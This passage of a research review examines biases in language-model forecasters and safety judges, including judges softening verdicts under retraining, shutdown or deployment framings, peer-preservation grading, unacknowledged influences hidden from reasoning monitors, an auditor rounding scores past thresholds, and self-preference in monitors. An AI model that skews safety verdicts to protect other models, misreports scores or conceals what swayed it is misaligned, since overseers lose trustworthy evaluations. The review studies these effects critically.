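Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues used the general method of changing one thing at a time in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tested 20 models for 30 biases, including optimism. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a management decision that differed in at least one carefully chosen respect. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, and in one version first asked whether it intended to allocate more than an arbitrary percentage, such as 87. They found evidence of every bias in at least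 some of the models. The models are now old, so the study is mainly useful as an early example of the method.

The seed test also assumes that the probability a model states is a fair measure of its degree of belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides some support for this. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probability and some requiring a decision, and tested whether a single degree of belief could account for all the answers. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief largely accounted for the answers, and their stated probabilities were relatively good measures of it. Weaker models were much less consistent.

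Some of the decisions included stated penalties for false alarms and missed cases, or betting odds. A single underlying belief predicted the strongest models' choices across these stakes, which suggests that the stakes mostly changed the decision threshold rather than the belief. In contrast, the small models tested by Yamin and colleagues gave different probabilities when the prompt described the consequences. Smolin and Wilder's main method, however, could fail to distinguish a change of threshold from a shift in belief that was similar in every case. The penalties were also for wrong decisions, and did not make kidney disease itself a better or worse outcome.

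*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tested for a related bias by repeating four studies of political reasoning. Models that were not assigned a persona did not show the human pattern of interpreting information to suit one's party or existing beliefs. This is mild evidence against a general tendency towards motivated reasoning in models. However, a model without an assigned party may have no side to favour, so the result is little evidence about models that have been given a reason to prefer one answer.

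### Do models learn more from good news?

An optimist might also respond more strongly to good news than to bad. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found this in models that learned from the results of their choices. The models adjusted their estimates more when an option they had chosen turned out better than expected than when it turned out worse. For options they had not chosen, bad news had more effect. In both cases they learned more from results that made their choice look right, which is closer to self-justification than to general optimism. Simulations in the paper also showed that uneven learning was rational in these tasks, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

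Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, found that bad news usually changed models' estimates more than good news did. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients and asked models for the probability that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B its previous estimate and new breathing measurements, which they had altered to show the patient getting better or worse by matching amounts. Slightly worse measurements raised the estimated risk by 16 points, while slightly better ones lowered it by 12. Much worse measurements raised it by 45 points, while much better ones lowered it by 26.

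Part of this gap arises because an estimate can have more room to move in one direction than the other. An estimate of 20 percent, for example, can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang corrected for this by measuring each change as a share of the available room, so that a rise from 20 to 60 and a fall from 20 to 10 both count as half. After this correction, subtle good news had slightly more effect than subtle bad news, but moderate and strong bad news still had more effect than good news of the same strength.

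This is the opposite of wishful thinking, and it resembles the severity effect in people. It could also be reasonable, because even when the changes are matched in size, a fall in a patient's oxygen level might be stronger evidence that they will need a ventilator than a rise is that they won't. The model was also a poor forecaster. It was barely better than chance at distinguishing patients who would need a ventilator from those who wouldn't, and answering 50 percent every time would have produced a smaller average squared error.

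In the same study, raising the previous estimate in the prompt from 10 to 90 percent while keeping the measurements fixed raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. Such experiments therefore need to control for what the model has already said. In a safety evaluation, a reassuring score from an earlier round could similarly lower a judge's next estimate of the risk, even if the judge had no preference about the result.

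### Forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasts about real events, unlike those about invented scenarios, can eventually be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had answers. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12 percentage points, Claude Sonnet by 7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but Spiro argues that this would have made the errors smaller.

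A "yes" can be good or bad, since a question may ask whether a vaccine will win approval or whether a war will break out. The result fits the idea that asking about an event makes it seem more likely, an effect that would also produce positive scores on Cho and Koshiyama's benchmark. Sorting the questions by whether "yes" was welcome would be more informative. If models overestimated welcome events by 15 points and unwelcome ones by 5, optimism would be a plausible explanation, although the two groups of questions would probably differ in other ways.

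For share prices, a rise is usually the welcome outcome. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) records daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies, most of them in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same share, all three calls were "buy" 97.0 percent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 percent after a fall. Only 20 of Claude's 1,109 calls were "sell". These figures exclude days when a model answered "hold", which may have been the usual answer when a model was uncertain.

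The calls are decisions, not probabilities, so a model could recommend buying a share that it rates only slightly more likely to rise than to fall. The unanimous buy calls were also right more often than shares rose in general, by 8.6 percentage points in calm markets and 7.0 after a fall. The results could reflect optimism, but they could also reflect a low threshold for buying or a reasonable assumption that large companies tend to grow.

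*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) tries to reduce optimism in share forecasts by intervening inside the model. The researchers asked a model to label news about a company as pointing to a positive or negative return, then adjusted the strength of an internal feature associated with positive sentiment. If turning this feature down makes forecasts less optimistic, positive sentiment is one cause of the optimism. That would not show that the model prefers the price to rise, because it may only be picking up the positive tone of the news.

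Consulting more models may not remove a lean toward good outcomes, whatever its cause. In Spiro's study the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.77, and in Zhang's it was 0.96. Zhang calculates that three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.96 that is 1.03 voters, so a panel of three safety judges with errors this correlated would be hardly more reliable than one.

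### Does a worse outcome seem more likely to a model?

For safety judgments, the effect of severity may matter more than optimism about exams and shares. If a model behaves like the people in Harris and colleagues' experiments, it will report a higher probability of harm when the harm would be worse, at least while someone can still prevent it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues which found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. That finding doesn't show whether severity changes the probability a model gives. Yamin and colleagues' results don't settle this either, because they don't show whether the stated probabilities went up or down.

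Copying the human experiment exactly would probably not work, because a model that can read the odds will most likely repeat them, as all the models did in Cho and Koshiyama's control. The evidence would have to leave room for judgment. A model could estimate the chance that a worn valve fails within a year from an inspector's notes that are identical in every prompt, except that a failure would spill water in one version and release chlorine in the other. Half of the prompts could add that an engineer will use the estimate to decide whether to replace the valve, and half that the estimate will only be archived. If chlorine raised the estimate only when the engineer would use it, the model would be raising its reported estimate as a precaution. If chlorine also raised the archived estimate, the severity of the leak would have changed how the model interpreted the notes.

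## Do language-model judges soften when told what a bad verdict will cause?

In the only direct test, by Gupta and colleagues, language-model judges became more lenient on one safety benchmark when their instructions mentioned the consequences of a bad verdict. On a second benchmark, two of the three judges did not. The researchers describe the leniency as consistent, but their tables support a weaker claim. They also did not check whether an equally long passage with nothing at stake would have had the same effect.

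### The experiment

Gupta and colleagues used a fixed pool of 1,520 answers so that every judge graded the same text under each set of instructions. Of these, 600 answered prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content, and 600 answered prompts from WildGuard, which contains adversarial prompts from real use. The other 320 answered questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary questions that tests general quality. For each benchmark, the pool had equal numbers of safe and helpful answers, borderline answers like the bleach description, refusals, and overtly harmful answers.

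The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-32B. The last is a smaller model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anyone can download these models, and all three were more than a year old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Each graded the answers under four system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before its task), making 18,240 judgments in total.

The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three added a short passage labelled as important context. In one, models with consistently low scores would face mandatory retraining, and in another they would be permanently shut down. In the third, models with consistently high safety scores would be released to millions of users.

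The largest shift on either safety benchmark came from DeepSeek-R1 on HarmBench's borderline answers, where it rated 33.1 percent unsafe at baseline and 23.3 percent under the deployment framing. The paper's appendix at one point attributes this drop to the threat of shutdown, but the results table gives 30.8 percent for shutdown, a drop of only 2.3 points.

MT-Bench produced some bigger drops, but it is a poor test of safety judgment. At baseline, DeepSeek-V3 called 55 percent of the refusals unsafe and Qwen 77 percent, even though refusing to answer an ordinary question endangers nobody. The judges seem to have used "unsafe" there to mean something closer to "bad".

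Verdicts on borderline answers changed most. On HarmBench, the rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points for borderline answers, compared with 2.2 for overtly harmful answers, 2.0 for safe ones and 0.6 for refusals. Borderline answers also showed the largest change on WildGuard, though it was only 1.3 points. This resembles the experiments on people, in which wishes had the most influence when the evidence was evenly balanced. But it doesn't point to a particular cause, because almost any disturbance will change the closest verdicts first.

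It is also unclear how many of the softer verdicts were mistakes, because the paper reports no human labels for the borderline answers. Even at baseline, the judges called fewer than half of the borderline answers on the safety benchmarks unsafe. Some of the leniency was an improvement. Qwen wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of HarmBench's safe answers at baseline and 7.3 percent under each of the three framings.

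### Recounting the results

Gupta and colleagues divide the HarmBench and WildGuard results into 72 comparisons, each measuring how one framing changed one judge's verdicts on one type of answer. They count 58 of these as lenient, including those in which nothing changed. However, their full tables contain 46 shifts towards "safe", 16 shifts towards "unsafe" and 10 comparisons with no change, so counting the unchanged ones as lenient gives 56.

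| Judge | HarmBench: more lenient | Unchanged | Stricter | WildGuard: more lenient | Unchanged | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 11 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 7 | 13 |

The shift toward leniency is clear on HarmBench. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient in most comparisons, while the other two judges became stricter more often than they softened.

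The paper's significance test assumes that each comparison has an even chance of coming out lenient, but it counts ties as lenient. Six of the ten ties come from Qwen's verdicts on refusals. Qwen called none of them unsafe under any instructions, so it had no room to become more lenient. Without the ties, 46 lenient results out of 62 would still be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent.

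The three lenient results are weaker evidence than they look, because the framings share a baseline and so the results aren't independent. Suppose the framings have no effect, and a judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts varies a little from run to run. If the baseline run has the highest rate, all three framings will look lenient. Each of the four runs is equally likely to be the highest, so this will happen a quarter of the time. With a separate baseline for each framing, all three would look lenient only an eighth of the time.

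One way to reduce the overlap between comparisons is to average the three framings, which leaves 12 comparisons for each benchmark. On HarmBench, the judges were more lenient in 11 and unchanged in one. On WildGuard, they were more lenient in six, stricter in five and unchanged in one. The comparisons still overlap somewhat because all three judges graded the same answers.

The paper's average shifts are also too large. It reports drops of 3.0 points for retraining, 2.6 for shutdown and 3.0 for deployment, supposedly averaged over both safety benchmarks. Recalculating from the full tables gives 2.2, 1.3 and 1.2. Qwen's published averages match its HarmBench results alone, so part of the calculation may have omitted WildGuard. Across all judges and framings, the average drop is 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. Without DeepSeek-V3, the WildGuard average shifts very slightly towards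 strictness.

Gupta and colleagues also tested five of the largest shifts answer by answer and report that all five were statistically significant. But they chose these five for their size from about a hundred comparisons, including those on MT-Bench, so small p-values are much less surprising. At least one p-value is also hard to reproduce. DeepSeek-V3 labeled ten fewer of MT-Bench's 80 borderline answers unsafe under the deployment framing, and the paper reports p < 0.001. A net change of ten can reach that level only in a one-sided test where no answer moved the other way.

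### Would any added text have done the same?

The framings differed in more than the stakes. The baseline prompt doesn't mention an evaluation, whereas the shutdown prompt mentions both "a critical safety audit" and decommissioning. Either the audit or the threat of decommissioning could have affected the verdicts. A better control would have been a passage of the same length with the same opening and a harmless ending, such as that the results will appear in alphabetical order. If judges soften just as much after reading that, the threat of shutdown isn't the cause.

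Small changes in wording can shift safety verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to 400 HarmBench requests using 12 versions of the grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm. It judged between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version. Even versions that differed only in surface phrasing produced rates up to 20.1 percentage points apart, about twice the largest shift from the stakes framings on the safety benchmarks.

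That comparison is a little unfair, because Zhang reports the gap between the most extreme of several prompts, and much of the variation was in copyright requests. For chemical and biological requests, the range was only 4.3 points. Still, a change of wording alone can easily cause the typical shift of one to three points.

Judges can also give different verdicts when nothing in the input has changed. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2 percent of outcomes changed when the researchers reran an identical comparison between two closely matched models. Safety verdicts may be steadier than that, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total. But Gupta and colleagues don't report rerunning their baseline, which would have shown how much their totals vary between identical runs. The omission matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which produced the largest shift and was the only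 judge they ran with deliberate randomness in its output.

*JudgeSense* (2026) uses this kind of baseline, comparing the effect of rewording a request with each judge's agreement with itself when the wording stays the same. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks.

Researchers can also test which words in a passage affect a model's judgments. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, studied language models that graded university computer-science exams. Some graded badly after reading a preamble about strictness, and the researchers traced this to two sentences about withholding credit, not to the stern tone. One of those sentences, an instruction never to give partial credit, was enough to make two of three models stop grading. Similar tests could separate the effect of "safety audit" from that of "decommissioned".

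A neutral passage might have had no effect on the verdicts in the stakes experiment. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* gave 13 safety judges explanations of slang or events that belonged to other prompts, and the judges' performance hardly changed. This makes it less likely that extra text alone softened the verdicts, but the evidence is limited because a misplaced explanation of slang doesn't look like an important notice about the evaluation.

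### A change of skill or a change of threshold?

The safe answers and the overtly harmful ones have known labels, so we can use the measures d' and c from signal detection theory to separate a loss of skill from leniency. On HarmBench, Qwen called 96.0 percent of the harmful answers unsafe at baseline and 92.0 percent under the threat of shutdown. For safe answers, the rates were 10.0 and 7.3 percent. Converting these rates to positions on a bell curve gives

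baseline: d' = 1.75 − (−1.28) = 3.03 and c = −0.5(1.75 − 1.28) = −0.23

shutdown: d' = 1.41 − (−1.45) = 2.86 and c = −0.5(1.41 − 1.45) = +0.02.

Qwen became slightly worse at telling harmful answers from safe ones, but the main change was a higher threshold for answering "unsafe". If c had moved to 0.02 and Qwen's ability to tell the answers apart had stayed the same, it would have flagged about 93 percent of the harmful answers and 6 percent of the safe ones, which is close to its actual rates.

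These changes come from flagging six fewer harmful answers and four fewer safe ones, out of 150 of each, so the small fall in d' could easily be noise. On WildGuard, under the same threat, Qwen still flagged 89.3 percent of harmful answers and flagged one more safe answer. Its c fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.34, a shift towards strictness.

As with any rise in c, the one on HarmBench could reflect either a higher threshold or a milder view of the answers.

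### The deployment result

Gupta and colleagues predicted that the prospect of wide deployment would make judges stricter, as decision theory also suggests. They found the opposite and named it the "deployment paradox", but it holds for only one of the safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, judges given the deployment framing were more lenient in nine of the 12 comparisons, stricter in two and unchanged in one. On WildGuard, they were more lenient in three, stricter in six and unchanged in three. DeepSeek-R1, which had shown the most striking leniency on HarmBench, became stricter on all four types of WildGuard answer.

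Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback has taught models to avoid conflict, so that any high-stakes evaluation makes them more agreeable. But a general habit like this should have appeared on WildGuard too, and it doesn't explain why all three judges became harsher towards refusals on MT-Bench under every framing.

Alternatively, the judges may favour the model they are evaluating. That would explain the deployment result, because a low score prevents the model's release, just as it takes the model out of service under the shutdown framing. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that models may grade a fellow model generously when a low grade means its shutdown, though a replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found them about as protective of a human employee facing dismissal. But if judges were protecting the evaluated model, we would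 expect the threat of permanent shutdown to have the largest effect. In the recalculated averages, retraining has the largest effect, and shutdown has about the same effect as deployment.

Something the three passages have in common seems to explain the HarmBench results better, since all three moved verdicts in the same direction despite their very different implications. They are compared with the same baseline, and they all present the task as an important safety evaluation. The baseline prompt didn't define "unsafe", so the added passages may have led the judges to look for danger and not flag answers that were merely poor. This could explain why Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 flagged fewer of the flawed answers on MT-Bench, but not why they flagged more of the refusals.

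### Did the judge hide its reasons?

Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any sign that it had considered the consequences of its verdicts, and report finding none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that people who monitor a judge's reasoning would not notice the bias. But finding zero matches is suspicious, because the search should also have caught many phrases unrelated to those consequences.

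The search terms included "consequence", "production", "permanently" and "shut down". A judge assessing instructions for making drugs or attacking a power grid could easily use any of them. The harmful reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-32B in *HarmThoughts* (2026) averaged about 39 sentences, though the model was answering prompts there, and its reasoning as a judge may well be shorter. But even if only one trace in a thousand contained a search term by accident, the chance of finding none in 4,560 would be about 1 percent.

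The search may never have reached the judges' reasoning. Gupta and colleagues ran the judges through OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, and looked for a marked block of reasoning. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens for Thinking Models* (2025), R1 and models derived from it return their reasoning in a field separate from the answer, so a program that looked for the block inside the answer would find nothing. Nothing in Gupta and colleagues' paper establishes that this happened. An easy way to check whether the program was reading the traces would be to search them for a word they must contain, such as "response".

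The paper's tables for DeepSeek-R1 are also incomplete, covering only 3,460 judgments under the three framings instead of 4,560. Most of the missing ones are from MT-Bench, and the paper doesn't explain their absence.

Other research also makes it seem unlikely that a model would never mention what influenced its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer. When the cue changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which acknowledged influential hints between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time.

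A hint about the right answer is more relevant to a task than a notice about deployment, so models may mention it more readily. These percentages also cover only cases in which the hint changed the answer, whereas the search in the stakes experiment covered every trace. But even if the framing changed just 3 percent of DeepSeek-R1's verdicts, and the model mentioned the stakes in only a tenth of those cases, the search should have found about 14 mentions.

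Young's keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of cases in the models' reasoning, but in only 28.6 percent in their answers. If the search in the stakes experiment covered only DeepSeek-R1's answers, with their one-sentence reasons, it left out the reasoning, where an admission was more likely to appear.

Judges' short explanations often leave out what influenced them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. On creative writing, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points, yet none of its explanations mentioned the dates. On factual questions, a Gemma model mentioned the dates in 46 percent of its explanations and a Qwen model in 57 percent, but the dates still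 swayed both. A developer therefore can't rely on explanations to reveal a bias, even if the reported rate of zero for Claude 3 Haiku turns out to be a programming error.

### Newer judges

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the stakes experiment, and Gupta and colleagues tested no proprietary models. But other irrelevant information has swayed newer judges. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (*Grounded but Not Immune*, 2026) gave four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, tools for checking whether an AI agent had completed its task. Adding a false note about an expert's verdict overturned up to 40 percent of the judgments that a judge had got right without it.

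This study did include a placebo passage of equal length. A note that named a source without making any claim had about the same effect as the placebo, so the false claim caused most of the shift. In 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated and reached the correct conclusion in its own words, then deferred to the expert in its verdict.

On four of the five datasets, a false claim that the agent had failed overturned more of the judges' correct verdicts than a false claim that it had succeeded. This counts against the idea that training has made models lenient whenever they evaluate something. But judges may respond differently to a threat of shutdown, which, unlike an expert's opinion, doesn't appear to be evidence about the right verdict.

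*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes behavior closer to leniency under pressure. An AI auditor scored 23 packages of research material, and in 17 cases it rounded its overall score up just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. The auditor may have avoided rejecting work that had nearly passed, or it may round up generously even without a threshold. Scoring the same packages with no threshold in the instructions would help distinguish these explanations.

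The closest test on Claude models is *Value Leakage*, which resembles the proposed experiment with seeds and a children's charity. The user asked for the most accurate numerical estimate, which would decide whether a good cause or a bad one received money. The models gave biased estimates. The bias was weaker when the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would pick the charity, so the moral importance of the outcome may matter as well as the user's apparent wishes. A model could also hold a more accurate estimate but report a biased one to steer the money.

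## Do language models judge their own work more kindly?

Language models often judge their own work more kindly, but it is rarely clear that ownership is the reason. Most models rank their own answers higher than other judges do. Familiar wording, blind spots or guessing on hard questions could all produce that pattern. Models acting as safety monitors also tend to judge an action more leniently when they have just taken it, though merely telling them that an action was theirs has much less effect.

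### Recognition or familiarity?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested language models as judges of news summaries. GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries, and models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. A judge must recognise its own work to favour it out of self-interest, so this result is consistent with that motive.

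Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require the judge to know whose text it is reading. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. A model's own writing has low perplexity because the model generates words to which it assigns high probability. Compared with human raters, the judges gave higher marks to low-perplexity text, whether or not they had written it.

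Later evidence is divided. The models in *Who Judges Matters* predicted text from their own family much better, giving each successive piece a typical probability of about 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for other families' text, which fits the familiarity account. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity.

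### Deserved and undeserved preference

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If it writes the better answer in 80 percent of comparisons, a perfect judge would choose its answer 80 percent of the time, so the model would not be biased for doing the same. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues warn that ignoring quality may make a judge look biased when the other models' answers are worse. They adjusted for quality using third-party ratings and still found that judges favoured answers from their own model families.

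*Who Judges Matters* shows how misleading an unadjusted comparison can be. Judges from the Qwen family gave Qwen's answers 62.0 percent support on average and other families' answers 46.0 percent, a gap of 16 points. Judges from the Yi family showed almost no gap. However, judges from other families also gave Qwen's answers high support (54.4 percent), and they gave Yi's answers low support (42.1 percent, compared with 49.7 percent from Yi's own judges). Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than judges from other families gave those same answers.

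Another approach is to use questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues did this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that much of this preference was deserved. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge chooses its own wrong answer, persisted particularly on questions the judge had handled badly. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" as a stand-in for quality and measures how far a judge's score for its own answer differs from them.

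### Testing a judge with somebody else's mistake

An answer key can show that a judge chose its own wrong answer, but not why. A model that failed a question may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model.

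Suppose a model gets a maths problem wrong and a rival gets it right. The researchers record the probability that the model, now acting as judge, votes for its own answer over the rival's. They then swap in a wrong answer from a third model, which they call a proxy, and record the probability that the judge votes for that over the same rival. Self-preference is the difference:

P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for proxy's wrong answer).

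If several other models also failed the problem, the researchers averaged over them. For open-ended tasks, they matched answers that gold judges rated below the rival's. They applied this baseline to four earlier experimental designs, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 queries. The results below are examples, and the proxy column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own worse answer (%) | Votes for proxy's worse answer (%) | Difference |
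|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Maths | 42.7 | 41.3 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Maths | 30.6 | 35.7 | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

Gemma voted for its own wrong answers to maths problems 42.7 percent of the time and for other models' wrong answers almost as often, which suggests little self-preference.

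Roytburg and colleagues summarise their results with three percentages, which different versions of the abstract describe differently. Their main results table has 54 rows, each for one judge on one type of task, and it shows what the figures measure:

- **89.6 percent** is the average relative fall in the measured rate after subtracting the proxy rate. Gemma's fall from 42.7 to 1.4, for example, counts as 96.7 percent. The average leaves out the four rows on news summaries, and including them would raise it to about 93.5 percent.
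- **51 percent** is roughly the share of rows in which the judge still preferred its own answers by a statistically significant amount (28 of 54).
- **44 percent** is, according to the paper, the share of experiments that should show no bias or a negative one. Only 21 of the 54 rows do, or 39 percent. The figure matches the share of rows without a significant preference when the news summaries are left out (22 of 50).

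The conference abstract of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* connects the 89.6 percent to "total self-preference probability mass", and the lay summary describes it as the share of reported instances that lack true self-preference, but neither description matches the table.

The average fall also doesn't show that nine-tenths of the bias in earlier research was imaginary. An unbiased judge would not have had an original rate of zero, so a large fall was likely from the start. A judge that tossed a coin would vote for its own wrong answers 50 percent of the time and for a proxy's wrong answers 50 percent of the time, and the calculation would give a fall of 100 percent. The average also includes falls of more than 100 percent, from judges that preferred other models' mistakes to their own. Capping those at 100 percent would lower the average to about 85 percent.

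The answers are also imperfectly matched, because two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. GPT-4's proxies were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. All three are newer than GPT-4 and may have written better summaries, which could explain why GPT-4 seems biased against itself on the same task that Panickssery and colleagues used.

Some self-preference survives the test, especially in larger models. A judge might choose its own wrong answer because it still judges that answer correct, so Roytburg and colleagues also ran an analysis using only proxies that had given the same wrong answer. Three of the four largest judges in that analysis still favoured their own version, by about 8 to 13 percentage points. A judge may be biased even if its self-preference loses statistical significance. Qwen2.5-7B preferred its own wrong maths answers by 9.4 points,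 but with only 29 problems the result narrowly missed significance.

### Self-preference in recent models

The models used as judges in that study are now old. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being shown which model had written each one. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked them, and all eight showed the effect.

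GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's bias was 0.97, which is close to the maximum possible because the other judges already ranked its answers about second. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers in the lower half, but still higher than the other judges did.

Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for the answer's quality, but doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol may have an unusual view of what makes a good medical answer and write its answers accordingly. It would then rank them higher than other judges do, even if it didn't favor them for being its own. A physician review could help settle which judge is right, but Ansari and colleagues have not finished it.

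Labelling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. If the bias came from loyalty to the judge's own model, the labels should have increased it. This is useful evidence against loyalty, but the labels could show a judge which answer was its own only if the judge could recognise its own model's name.

Wording seems to matter more than names. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models choose story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model made 30 selections of 20 sentences, and all ten then scored every selection. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made them 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

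Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections more than a point higher than others' on a seven-point scale, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference. That analysis left out two judges that used little of the scale, putting at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Chae and colleagues reached the same conclusion in another analysis that included those two and let the bias vary between judges. If models simply liked whatever resembled their own choices, some self-preference should have remained after the adjustments. The result doesn't rule out a preference for familiar wording, because the models only made selections and didn't write any text.

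### Mistakes that the author cannot see

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference persists when the judge only has to check a fact. They used yes-or-no criteria that a computer could verify, such as whether a program passes a particular test. Among programs that failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own programs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference.

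GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so both kinds of error that the ratio compares were fairly rare. Most other ratios were between 0.8 and 2.2, though GPT-oss-120B's was about 6.

A strong programmer's bugs may be harder to find, so judges would be more likely to pass its failed programs by mistake. To check this, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 and 15 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and 0 in the easiest, so difficulty explains only part of the effect.

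Even the remainder may reflect a blind spot rather than favouritism. A programmer who forgets that a list can be empty will probably forget it again when reviewing the code. GPT-5 could likewise miss a bug because of the misunderstanding that led it to write the bug. Averaging the difficulty over 12 judges would not remove a blind spot peculiar to GPT-5. Such a blind spot is as dangerous as favouritism for someone relying on the review, but the remedy is a reviewer with different blind spots, not necessarily a less self-interested one.

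On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general strictness would predict. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that described a fault in the answer or concerned emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. The fault and emergency criteria are probably the closest to safety judgments in these comparisons.

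The size of the effect depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 1.7 times as likely to pass its own failing programs as those of unrelated models, but it judged its own work slightly more harshly than others' in the medical test. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges preferred their own outputs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own across a mixture of subjects.

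### Rating an action the model has just taken

Self-attribution bias is a different effect, tested by keeping the model, the action and the question the same and changing only where the action appears in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues studied it in ten models. In the baseline condition, the user presents an action in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" condition, the user asks for a rating after the action appears as something the model did earlier in the conversation. In the "same turn" condition, the model acts and rates the action in one response.

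This design avoids several of the problems above. If GPT-5 tends to overlook empty lists or favor its own style, it has the same tendency in both the new conversation and the old one.

In one experiment, the models wrote patches (small changes to existing software) to fix reported problems, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

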